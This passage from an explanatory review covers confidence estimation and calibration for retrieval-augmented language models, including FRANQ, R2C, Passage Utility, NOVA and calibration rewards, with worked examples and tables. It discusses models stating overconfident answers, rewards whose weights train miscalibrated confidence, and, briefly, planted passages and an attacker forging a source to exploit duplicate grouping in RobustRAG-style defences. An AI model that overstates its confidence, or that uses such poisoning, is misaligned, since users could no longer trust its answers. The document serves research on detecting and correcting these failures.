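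The size of the reversal is very uncertain. The 95% interval for Qwen's AUROC with one passage runs from 0.069 to 0.398. Only seven of those answers were supported, so moving one of them from one end of the ranking to the other could change the AUROC by 0.14. These were also the worst combinations, and Ansari and Agrahari report one passage and two or more as separate groups, so some of the recovery may reflect a different sample. Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA reached only 0.634 with two passages and 0.620 with four, so adding passages doesn't always make perplexity reliable.

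Some of the failures may not be overconfidence either. Ansari and Agrahari found responses that openly declined to answer but repeated a name that appeared in the question and in none of the passages. If a judge labels such a response unsupported, its low perplexity counts as a failure of the uncertainty score, even though the model has claimed nothing.

On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, and average token probability had 0.632. Other models wrote the answers, so the scoring models had not chosen the words themselves, but nobody had planted the errors. The perplexity result is therefore probably a better guide to performance on ordinary answers than the range of 0.81 to 0.91.

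### Passage Utility

One alternative is to score the passages instead of the answer. The Passage Utility method of Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trains a small network to predict whether a given model can answer a question correctly from a given passage. It learns from training questions with known answers:

1. The model answers each question from one passage at a time.
2. A larger language model judges whether the answer is correct (*a* is 1 or 0), and an entailment model estimates how far the passage supports it (*e* is between 0 and 1).
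3. The passage's utility is the average of the two, $v = (a + e)/2$.
4. The network learns to predict utility from the question and passage alone, with more useful passages scoring higher by a set margin.

If the website leads the model to answer 1932, with *e* = 0.9, its utility is (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45. An archive passage that leads to 1934, with the same *e*, has a utility of 0.95. When a new question arrives, the network scores each retrieved passage, and the confidence in the answer is the highest of these scores:

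$$\hat{c} = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} v(q, p)$$

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared the method with perplexity, semantic entropy and p(true). For p(true), the model sees the question, the passages, its own answer and several sampled alternatives, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is right. These are AUROCs for detecting incorrect answers, averaged over six question sets with five passages per question:

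| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | p(true) | Passage Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Passage Utility's clearest advantage was on RefuNQ, which contains questions about things that do not exist. It scored 0.80 to 0.82, and no other method in the table exceeded 0.68. For Llama, its whole lead over p(true) comes from this set, and on TriviaQA it scored 0.78 against p(true)'s 0.88. Passage Utility takes much less compute to run, though, because p(true) needs ten sampled answers and a long prompt with 20 worked examples.

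A passage can lead a model to a wrong answer and still fully support that answer. Ranking passages by entailment alone, without training on correctness, lowered the average AUROC on development questions from 0.79–0.81 to 0.71–0.73.

The network doesn't take the answer as input, so answers of 1932 and 1934 from the same three passages would get the same score. Taking the maximum score also hides disagreement between passages, because one high-scoring passage is enough for high confidence whatever the others contain. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that questions needing several passages may need the scores combined differently. They also trained a separate network for each model and task, and each network requires training questions with known answers.

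### FRANQ and the split between support and truth

Fadeeva and colleagues turned their split between support and truth into a method called FRANQ. It estimates each of the three probabilities with a different score:

| Quantity | Long answers, claim by claim | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is supported | AlignScore | AlignScore |
| Chance that it is true if supported | Its token probability with passages | Semantic entropy |
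| Chance that it is true if unsupported | Its token probability without passages | Sum of eigenvalues |

The earlier bridge example of this split came to about 0.49, because two sources disagreed about the year. If a supported answer instead has a 0.7 chance of being true, and the other invented numbers stay the same, FRANQ gives:

$$(0.95 \times 0.7) + (0.05 \times 0.2) = 0.665 + 0.01 = 0.675$$

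This is still well below the 0.95 chance that the answer is supported.

The raw scores in the second and third rows are not probabilities of truth, so Fadeeva and colleagues convert them with isotonic regression. This method uses labelled examples to fit a non-decreasing step function that maps each raw score to the share of claims with similar scores that were true. In the main version of FRANQ, they fit one function to supported claims and another to unsupported claims.

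When support is close to certain, the total depends almost entirely on the second probability. In the example, raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the total from 0.675 to 0.865. In long answers, this probability comes from the claim's token probability with the passages in the prompt, and copying from the passages inflates that token probability. Calibration can lower it to the usual accuracy of supported claims, but two copied claims with the same raw score still get the same calibrated probability, even if one comes from a false passage.

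Fadeeva and colleagues encountered this problem when half of the passages contained planted errors. For answers supported by the passages, the model's probability without passages worked best. That makes sense for the bridge, where the model gives "1932" a probability of only 0.2 from memory. But using that probability would also lower confidence in a correct passage about recent news that the model had never learned.

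The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It is 0 if discarding the least confident answers is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any correct one. On short questions, averaged over four question sets, the main version of FRANQ was best for three of four models, but its lead was only 0.01 to 0.02. With Llama 3B, for example, it scored 0.541, against 0.525 for semantic entropy alone. With planted errors it scored 0.478, and a standard classifier given the same three scores reached 0.471.

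The results on long answers were less stable. A version that ignored support when calibrating the scores had the best PRR on Gemma 4B, at 0.401, but scored −0.047 on Llama 8B, slightly worse than random. The main version scored 0.208 and 0.184, respectively. Such swings are unsurprising with only 76 questions and few false claims, but they make it hard to know which version to choose for a new model. The evidence for separating support from truth is stronger than the evidence for this particular way of estimating the parts.

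FRANQ added 1.7 seconds to an average answer time of 2.2 seconds in a test on short questions. Its accuracy levelled off after about 120 labelled examples for short answers and 300 for long ones.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) also compares probabilities with and without retrieved text, for questions about images. Its method, LeMUQ, computes the token probabilities of the same answer four times: with both the image and the passages, with only the image, with only the passages, and with neither. A small trained model combines these probabilities into one score. The score's average AUROC was 0.88 when the training and test conditions matched, but results were mixed on a different answering model.

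### R2C and repeated searches

Some systems search several times before they answer. They write a query, read the results, reason about them and write another query. An early search that goes wrong can then mislead every later step. R2C, or Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, tests how easily a change along the way would alter the answer. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, describe the procedure as follows:

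1. The system runs normally and gives an answer $\hat{a}$.
2. R2C randomly picks one of three changes. It can reword a search query, tell the model to treat the earlier results as unhelpful and search again, or have the model check its final answer against the documents.
3. For the first two changes, it also picks a random step at which to intervene. The system continues from there to a new answer $a_b$.
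4. After *B* such runs, the confidence is the share of new answers that match the original:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[a_b = \hat{a}]$$

This still measures agreement among samples, but the passages can now differ from run to run. In the bridge example, a reworded query might retrieve the archive. If four of ten runs then answered 1934, the confidence in 1932 would be 0.6 instead of 1.0.

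Soudani and colleagues tested five multi-step systems on 500 questions from each of three question sets, with Qwen2.5 7B as the model in each. R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82 and p(true), the next best, 0.77. Predictive entropy scored 0.49 and semantic entropy 0.58. Four methods that measure agreement among runs differed in how much of the process they repeated:

| What changes between runs | Different documents retrieved per question | Average AUROC |
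|---|---|---|
| Only the last step, with the documents kept | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| The whole run, from the beginning | 15.4 | 0.74 |
| Everything after a random step | 16.4 | 0.77 |
| R2C | 24.7 | 0.82 |

The pattern fits the idea that agreement is more informative when the evidence varies, but it doesn't prove it, because R2C also makes the model criticise its reasoning and check its answer. With SelfAsk, one of the systems, the answer check alone did better than the full mixture.

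R2C needed about three extra runs to match the restart methods' results with ten, which cut the generated text from about 1,700 tokens to 700. It also works without token probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini in three of the systems, it averaged 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the next best method.

New searches help only if there is better evidence to find. If every page that mentions the bridge copied the website's date, all ten runs would answer 1932 however the system worded its queries. The experiments used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they do not show how R2C would perform on the open web, where copied errors may be common.

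### Choosing a score

The choice depends on which failure matters most and on how much access the provider gives to the model.

| Score | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss | Access and data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or token probability | A detail that conflicts with passages containing the answer | A fluent answer from memory when passages lack the answer; a false passage | Token probabilities |
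| Agreement among samples | An answer that varies although the passages stay the same | An answer copied from the same false passage every time | Text output from about ten calls; some versions also use token probabilities |
| p(true) | A wrong answer that the model rejects on a second look | A wrong answer about something that does not exist | Token probabilities, sampled answers and worked examples |
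| Support checker, such as AlignScore | A claim that no passage supports | A false passage | Text of the answer and passages |
| Passage Utility | Passages from which the model tends to answer wrongly | Conflict between passages | Question and passages; for training, text output and questions with known answers |
| FRANQ | An unsupported claim that is probably false | A false passage, unless the model's memory casts doubt on it | Token probabilities, with sampled answers for short questions; 100 to 300 labelled examples |
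| R2C | An answer that changes when the search changes | An error that every search returns | Text output, control over the search steps and three to ten extra runs |

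## Bringing confidence back in line with the evidence

Overconfident answers have different causes, and correcting one may not correct the others. If a prompt contains text from a website and from a copy of that site, the system should count them as one source. If the retrieved passages lack the answer, the system should search again or decline to answer. If the model states 95% confidence in every answer, its developers have to retrain it or rescale its confidence scores.

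### The survey's five remedies

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list five methods for reducing overconfidence:

| Method | What it does | Fault it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal Uncertainty Calibration (VUC) | Adjusts how much the model hedges | Wording that is too certain |
| SelfCheckGPT | Compares several sampled answers | Claims that change from sample to sample |
| Iterative Feedback Learning (IFL) | A critic model reviews the answer and its citations, and the generator revises it | Reliance on too few sources |
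| RLKF | Trains the model to match its certainty to what it knows | Confident guesses from memory |
| SAPLMA | A classifier flags confident statements that are probably false | False claims stated flatly |

Zhao and colleagues credit SelfCheckGPT with reducing reliance on dominant references and choosing the sample that best agrees with the retrieved text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), who introduced the method, make a narrower claim. They call it "zero-resource" hallucination detection, meaning it consults no outside documents. It compares samples with one another and flags claims that vary. If all ten samples copy 1932 from the same website, it won't flag that claim or make the model use the archive.

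IFL is the only method in the table that directly targets reliance on a few sources, because its critic pushes the generator to include more varied references. But a critic that counts citations would score an answer higher for citing both the website and the blog that copied it. To avoid this, it would have to count original sources instead.

RLKF and SAPLMA both concern what the model learned in training. They may help when a model guesses from memory, but neither checks whether a passage supports the claim. RLKF also involves further training, although Zhao and colleagues say the methods in their pipeline need no fine-tuning.

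In the original VUC method, Ji and colleagues (2025) adjust an internal feature of the model that controls how hedged its wording is, though VUC has also been presented as a prompting technique that adds words such as "likely". The original method matches the wording to the model's own uncertainty, which can be low when the model copies a false passage.

### Why more hedging may not help

Adding hedges to every answer can reduce overconfidence without helping readers find the errors. If half of a system's answers are correct, and an instruction to hedge lowers its confidence in every answer from 90% to 70%, the expected calibration error (ECE) halves but the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Hedges are informative only if the system hedges more on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

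Xuan and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which softens all confidence scores by the same rule, on three search agents, each with three question sets. ECE fell in all nine comparisons, by between 0.025 and 0.072, and AUROC did not change in any. They used a fixed temperature of 1.5 instead of tuning it, so a better setting might have lowered ECE further, but it could not have improved AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked.

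A more detailed prompt can reduce calibration error but make confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues told four models to judge each passage and follow explicit rules about conflicting and irrelevant text. Average ECE improved from 0.405 with a plain prompt to 0.350, but AUROC fell in three of the four models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B, from 0.654 to 0.571.

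### Answering from each source separately

When several passages share one source, a system can keep that source from dominating by never letting the model see all the passages at once:

1. The system groups passages that share an origin.
2. The model answers the question from one group at a time, or says that the group doesn't contain an answer.
3. The system merges answers that mean the same thing and counts the groups behind each.
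4. The final response gives the leading answer, mentions any disagreement and takes its confidence from the counts.

In the bridge example, the website and the blog form one group, which gives 1932, and the archive forms another, which gives 1934. Because each date has one group behind it, the response should report both dates. The ordinary prompt instead led to "1932" with 95% confidence.

The share of groups that agree is not itself a probability. If two answers are equally likely at first, and each independent source favours the truth by *r* to 1, then $n_A$ groups for answer *A* and $n_B$ for answer *B* give:

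$$\text{odds on } A = r^{\,n_A - n_B}$$

With *r* = 4, a single unopposed source justifies 80% confidence, while three groups against one justify 94%, even though the share of groups that agree is lower (75% rather than 100%). A system therefore needs an estimate of *r*, which its developers could get from questions with known answers.

Xiang and colleagues (2024) use separate answering in RobustRAG, a defence against planted passages. Because the model reads each passage in isolation, a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. This makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage. In a simple vote, replacing one honest passage with a planted one takes at most one vote from the leading answer and gives one to its rival. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and its nearest rival has $v_2$, then *t* planted passages cannot change the result as long as:

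$$v_1 - v_2 > 2t$$

Suppose seven of ten passages give 1934, two give 1932 and one gives no date. The date 1934 leads by five, so replacing any two passages with planted ones can't overturn it, whatever they contain. Replacing three could, by leaving four passages for 1934 and five for 1932. RobustRAG combines keywords or next-word probabilities instead of whole answers, so its exact bound is different, but the reasoning is similar.

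The guarantee limits how far an attacker can change the answer, but it doesn't ensure that the original answer was true. If seven ordinary pages had copied the wrong year, the vote would protect that error just as it would protect a correct answer. Grouping copies helps here, but an attacker could exploit it by reproducing the archive's page with a different year, hoping that the system will treat the two as copies and keep the false one. The system should therefore merge passages only if they also give the same answer.

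Answering separately for each group also takes more computation. Ten groups need ten calls to the model plus a step to combine the results, though the calls can run in parallel and each prompt is short.

A more serious drawback is that some questions, such as where the bridge's designer was born, may have no answer in any single passage. The system could split such a question into "Who designed the bridge?" and "Where was that person born?", then answer each part separately.

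### Declining to answer

When the evidence is weak, the system has to decide whether an answer is worth the risk. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *L*, and declining be worth 0. If *p* is the probability of being correct, answering is worthwhile when:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. It should decline to name a single year for the bridge, because the evidence justifies only 50% confidence. A model whose confidence score is 95% would answer anyway, so the rule depends on accurate confidence scores.

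Researchers describe a policy for when a model should answer or abstain by its coverage, the share of questions answered, and its risk, the share of those answers that are bad. Joren and colleagues built one by combining the model's own confidence with a label for whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. They report that the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

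Qiu and colleagues base their decision on support alone. SURE-RAG scores each pair of claim and passage, combines the scores and subtracts a penalty:

$$s = P(\text{supported}) - \beta u$$

The penalty *u*, weighted by β, grows when evidence is missing, passages conflict or the classifier's prediction is uncertain. The system answers if "supported" is the most likely label and *s* reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows risk as a percentage at three levels of coverage. An answer counts as bad here if the passages do not support it, even if it is true.

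| Score | 30% coverage | 50% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 31.8 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Average passage score | 25.9 | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4 | 36.0 | 54.6 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 16.7 | 35.1 | 54.9 |

If a system answered 30 of 100 questions, about five of its answers would be unsupported with SURE-RAG and about eight with the average passage score. SURE-RAG's advantage shrinks when the system answers 50 questions and disappears when it answers 70.

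The test set probably explains the disappearance. The method's supported answers made up about 32% of all examples at both 50% and 70% coverage. Only about a third of the examples seem to have been supported, so the method had almost none left to add after 50% coverage. Even a perfect ranking would have had a risk of just over 50% at 70% coverage.

Calibrating SURE-RAG reduced its expected calibration error from 0.030 to 0.020 but left the risk at 30% coverage almost unchanged. As with hedging, calibration made the probabilities more accurate but did little to change how the answers ranked.

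The results give less support to SURE-RAG's particular design. Removing its measures of conflict and disagreement did not reduce classification accuracy. Removing the retrieval scores lowered macro-F1 from 0.895 to 0.837, but those scores came from the way Qiu and colleagues built the data. When they used scores from BM25, an ordinary retriever, macro-F1 was 0.835, no better than with no retrieval scores. They also give no risk figures for the model that read all the passages together, which classified about as accurately.

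### Searching again

If better evidence may exist, a system can look for it instead of declining to answer. SURE-RAG only answers or declines, but its three labels suggest different next steps. If the evidence is insufficient, the system can search for the missing fact, such as the designer's birthplace. If the passages refute the answer, it can revise the answer. If two sources conflict, it can look for a third that did not copy from either.

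Repeated searches, like a longer source list, make a lenient checker more likely to accept an unsupported answer at some point. A system that searches again should limit the number of attempts and keep the evidence from earlier searches, including anything that contradicted the answer.

### Training on noisy passages

Liu and colleagues try to correct the model itself. Their experiment with planted passages had shown that models stay confident when passages conflict, so they wrote three rules for how a model should respond:

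- **Conflict independence.** If the passages contradict one another, the model should give the answer and confidence that it would give without any passages.
- **Noise invariance.** Adding irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- **Parametric fallback.** If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory.

In the earlier notation, conflict independence requires $f(q, \mathcal{P}) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$, and noise invariance requires $f(q, \mathcal{P}) \approx f(q, \mathcal{P} \setminus \mathcal{P}_{\text{irr}})$, where $\mathcal{P}_{\text{irr}}$ is the set of irrelevant passages.

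NOVA, their training method, turns the rules into examples in five steps. The counts are for Llama 3.1 8B.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes misleading, related and irrelevant passages for HotpotQA questions. The researchers assemble prompts with a conflict, prompts with the correct passage and useless ones, and prompts with only useless passages.
2. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, 96,000 in all. In each response it judges the passages, then gives an answer and a confidence.
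3. A program keeps the 78,200 responses it can read, then the 35,255 that judge the passages correctly, then the 28,790 that mention the rules.
4. For each question, the program keeps the response with the best Brier score, which leaves 4,895.
5. The researchers keep the 2,801 questions that survived for all four models, then balance the three kinds of prompt. The remaining 1,945 responses become the training set.

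NOVA trains each model on its own responses, so it doesn't need a stronger model to supply the reasoning, but it did need Gemini to write the passages.

The filters enforce the rules only loosely. To check whether a response follows them, the program looks for words such as "rules" or "Step 4". Conflict independence requires comparing the response with what the model would have said without passages, but no filter does this.

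Choosing the attempt with the best Brier score could also teach overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly. In 16 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.75<sup>16</sup>, or 99%, chance of answering correctly at least once. If a correct attempt also has a stated confidence of 100%, its Brier score is perfect and the program keeps it. The model is then trained to express full confidence on a question it usually gets wrong. The later filters may reduce this effect, and the overall results suggest that it did not cancel the benefits.

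### How much NOVA improves calibration

Liu and colleagues report average ECE improvements of 10.9 percentage points in-domain and 8.0 percentage points out-of-domain across four models, compared with a plain prompt.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three constructed passages | 0.405 | 0.296 | 10.9 | 27% |
| Five constructed passages | 0.277 | 0.198 | 8.0 | 29% |
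| Wikipedia passages from BM25 | 0.464 | 0.318 | 14.6 | 32% |
| Wikipedia passages from Contriever | 0.492 | 0.300 | 19.1 | 39% |

In the second row, "out-of-domain" means that the prompts contained five passages instead of the three used in training. The first row already averages over four question sets, although the training questions came only from HotpotQA. The improvements with ordinary retrieval are the most useful result because they show that training on artificial passages carries over to real ones.

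The models' confidence also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better. With three constructed passages, average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Accuracy rose by one to two points in three models but fell by about five in Llama 3.1 8B.

The detailed prompt alone produced about half of the fall in ECE, but it made the ranking worse. Training on answers and confidences without the reasoning left average ECE at 0.406, the same as with a plain prompt. Learning to judge the passages before stating a confidence therefore appears to matter.

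Even after training, average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.30 in three of the four tests, so a user could not rely on a stated confidence of 90%. The tests also covered only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and short factual answers.

### When conflict sends the model back to memory

The conflict rule would work well for the original bridge question. The model gives "1932" a probability of only 0.2 from memory, so falling back on memory would produce a confidence of 20%. That is somewhat too low, since the two independent sources justify 50%, but it is closer than 95%.

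The rule fails when the model's memory is out of date. Suppose a user asks when the bridge last closed for repairs, and the model learned in training that it closed in 2019. One new passage dates a closure to March 2026, and another dates it to May 2026. They disagree about the month, but both show that 2019 is out of date. Under the rule, the model would discard both passages and answer 2019 as confidently as before.

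A model's memory is generally a poor fallback for questions about recent news. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered only 9% of these questions correctly from memory. Choosing at random between two conflicting passages, one of them correct, would give the right answer half the time.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that memory can be stale and describe the rule as a cautious way to set confidence, not the best way to find the truth. But it may not work even for that purpose. In their own results, all four models had higher average ECE without passages than with ordinary retrieval, so returning to memory could replace one overconfident answer with another.

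They also tested the rules by replacing only some of the original responses with NOVA's. Replacing those for questions with at least two highly relevant passages, where conflicts can arise, lowered Llama's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.336. NOVA therefore improved calibration on such questions, but going back to memory may not be the reason, since simply lowering confidence whenever passages disagree could have the same effect. NOVA's improvement in the *Simpsons* example came from such a drop in confidence, from 80% to 10%.

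Under a safer rule, the model would treat its memory as one more source and give it less weight on subjects that change. In the repair example, it would reject the 2019 date, report that the bridge closed in spring 2026 and say that the sources disagree about the month. Neither rule helps if every passage repeats the same false date.

### Separating missing evidence from conflicting evidence

A confidence of 50% can mean that a system has no evidence or that it has strong evidence on both sides. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train models to decline by keeping these cases apart. For *K* possible categories, the system estimates an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each and calculates:

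$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in category *k*, and *u* is the share left uncommitted. With two categories and no evidence, both beliefs are 0 and *u* is 1. With nine units of evidence for each, both beliefs are 0.45 and *u* is 0.1. An ordinary probability would be 50% in both cases.

ERA sorts questions into four categories by whether the model knows the answer from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain it. The model should decline to answer only if neither source has the answer. In that case, training discourages even the correct answer so that the model does not learn to make lucky guesses.

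The system makes one estimate from the question alone and another from the question with its passages. It then calculates how strongly they disagree about whether the passages support an answer:

$$\kappa = m_{\text{mem}}(\text{yes})\,m_{\text{RAG}}(\text{no}) + m_{\text{mem}}(\text{no})\,m_{\text{RAG}}(\text{yes})$$

Each *m* is the sum of the relevant beliefs. If the estimate from the question alone assigns 0.2 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no", and the estimate with passages assigns 0.8 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", then κ is 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.5. Training gives extra weight to examples with a high κ if the estimate with passages is fairly certain.

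Shin and colleagues describe κ as conflict between memory and retrieved evidence, but it mainly measures how much reading the passages changes the system's expectation of finding support. One of its estimates comes from a question without passages, and its "yes" covers the two categories in which the passages contain the answer. Because κ does not compare the remembered answer with the one in the passages, a model that remembers 1932 and reads 1934 would not necessarily produce a high score.

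They compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that trains models to answer or decline using the same four kinds of case. The figures are percentages, except for overall F1, which combines the quality of answering and declining.

| Model and method | Attempted answers that were correct | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
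| Qwen3 8B, DTA | 41.0 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 53.2 | 62.2 | 40.8 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 54.4 | 49.0 | 59.6 | 0.524 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 68.0 | 53.7 | 75.9 | 0.604 |

ERA improved both answering and declining with Llama. With Qwen, it answered more questions correctly but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones, and almost half of its attempted answers were still wrong. The overall F1 score doesn't show this difference, which matters if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

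### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. Xuan and colleagues did this for search agents after their pilot found that search raised confidence in wrong answers. Their Margin-Separated Calibration Reward, for a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1, is:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

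Both weights are positive. A correct answer earns at least 1, even with zero confidence, while a wrong answer earns at most 0, and less as its confidence rises.

A reward encourages honesty if the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. To check this, suppose that probability is *p*. The expected reward is:

$$E(q) = p\bigl[1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr)\bigr] - (1-p)\,\beta_2 q^2$$

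Setting its derivative to zero gives $2p\beta_1(1-q) = 2(1-p)\beta_2 q$, and therefore:

$$q^* = \frac{p\beta_1}{p\beta_1 + (1-p)\beta_2}$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, $q^*$ equals *p* only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. Unequal weights reward a systematic error:

| True probability | Best *q* if β₁ is twice β₂ | Best *q* if equal | Best *q* if β₂ is twice β₁ |
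|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% |

The formula allows any positive weights, so the model's calibration depends on which weights developers choose. Doubling the weight on correct answers would train a model to be overconfident, even though the reward would still penalize confident mistakes.

An alternative reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts λ times the squared error of the confidence. It encourages honest confidence for any positive λ, but it can weaken the incentive to answer correctly. If λ = 1 and the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, the expected reward is $p^2$, so raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. With both weights equal to 1, the margin-separated reward has an expected value of $p + p^2$, so the same improvement adds 0.11.

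That difference may explain the training results. With λ = 1, ECE was very low, but accuracy fell below that of the original search agent in eight of nine comparisons. On Natural Questions, the smallest model's accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%. A system can have excellent calibration even when most of its answers are wrong, provided its confidence is correspondingly low.

### Results with the calibration reward

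The margin-separated reward largely avoided this loss. The table shows ECE before and after training for models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The agents were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, was used only for testing.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.699 → 0.286 | 0.610 → 0.192 |
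| Qwen3 4B | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.408 → 0.269 | 0.287 → 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.424 → 0.326 | 0.441 → 0.150 |

The often-quoted reduction of "up to 68%" is relative and comes from the 3B model on SimpleQA-verified. The smallest reduction in the table is 23%, for the 7B model on HotpotQA. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points, and AUROC rose in all nine comparisons, so the training did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount.

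The models' stated confidences may have been crude, however. For the two smaller models, ECE and the Brier score after training were within 0.003 of each other on every question set. This would happen if the models almost always stated a confidence close to 0% or 100%. Such confidences can flag doubtful answers but cannot distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being correct from one with an 85% chance.

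The reward also depends only on whether the answer matches a reference, so a model can earn the full reward for a correct guess that no passage supports. A system trained this way still needs a separate check on its claims and citations.

Xuan and colleagues trained the agents with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on SimpleQA-verified with live web search. ECE fell from 0.213 to 0.175 in the 3B model, from 0.140 to 0.034 in the 4B model and from 0.204 to 0.176 in the 7B model. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.82 in the 3B model but fell from 0.83 to 0.77 in the 4B model and from 0.83 to 0.79 in the 7B model. Stated confidence became more accurate overall in all three models, but in the 4B and 7B models it became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.
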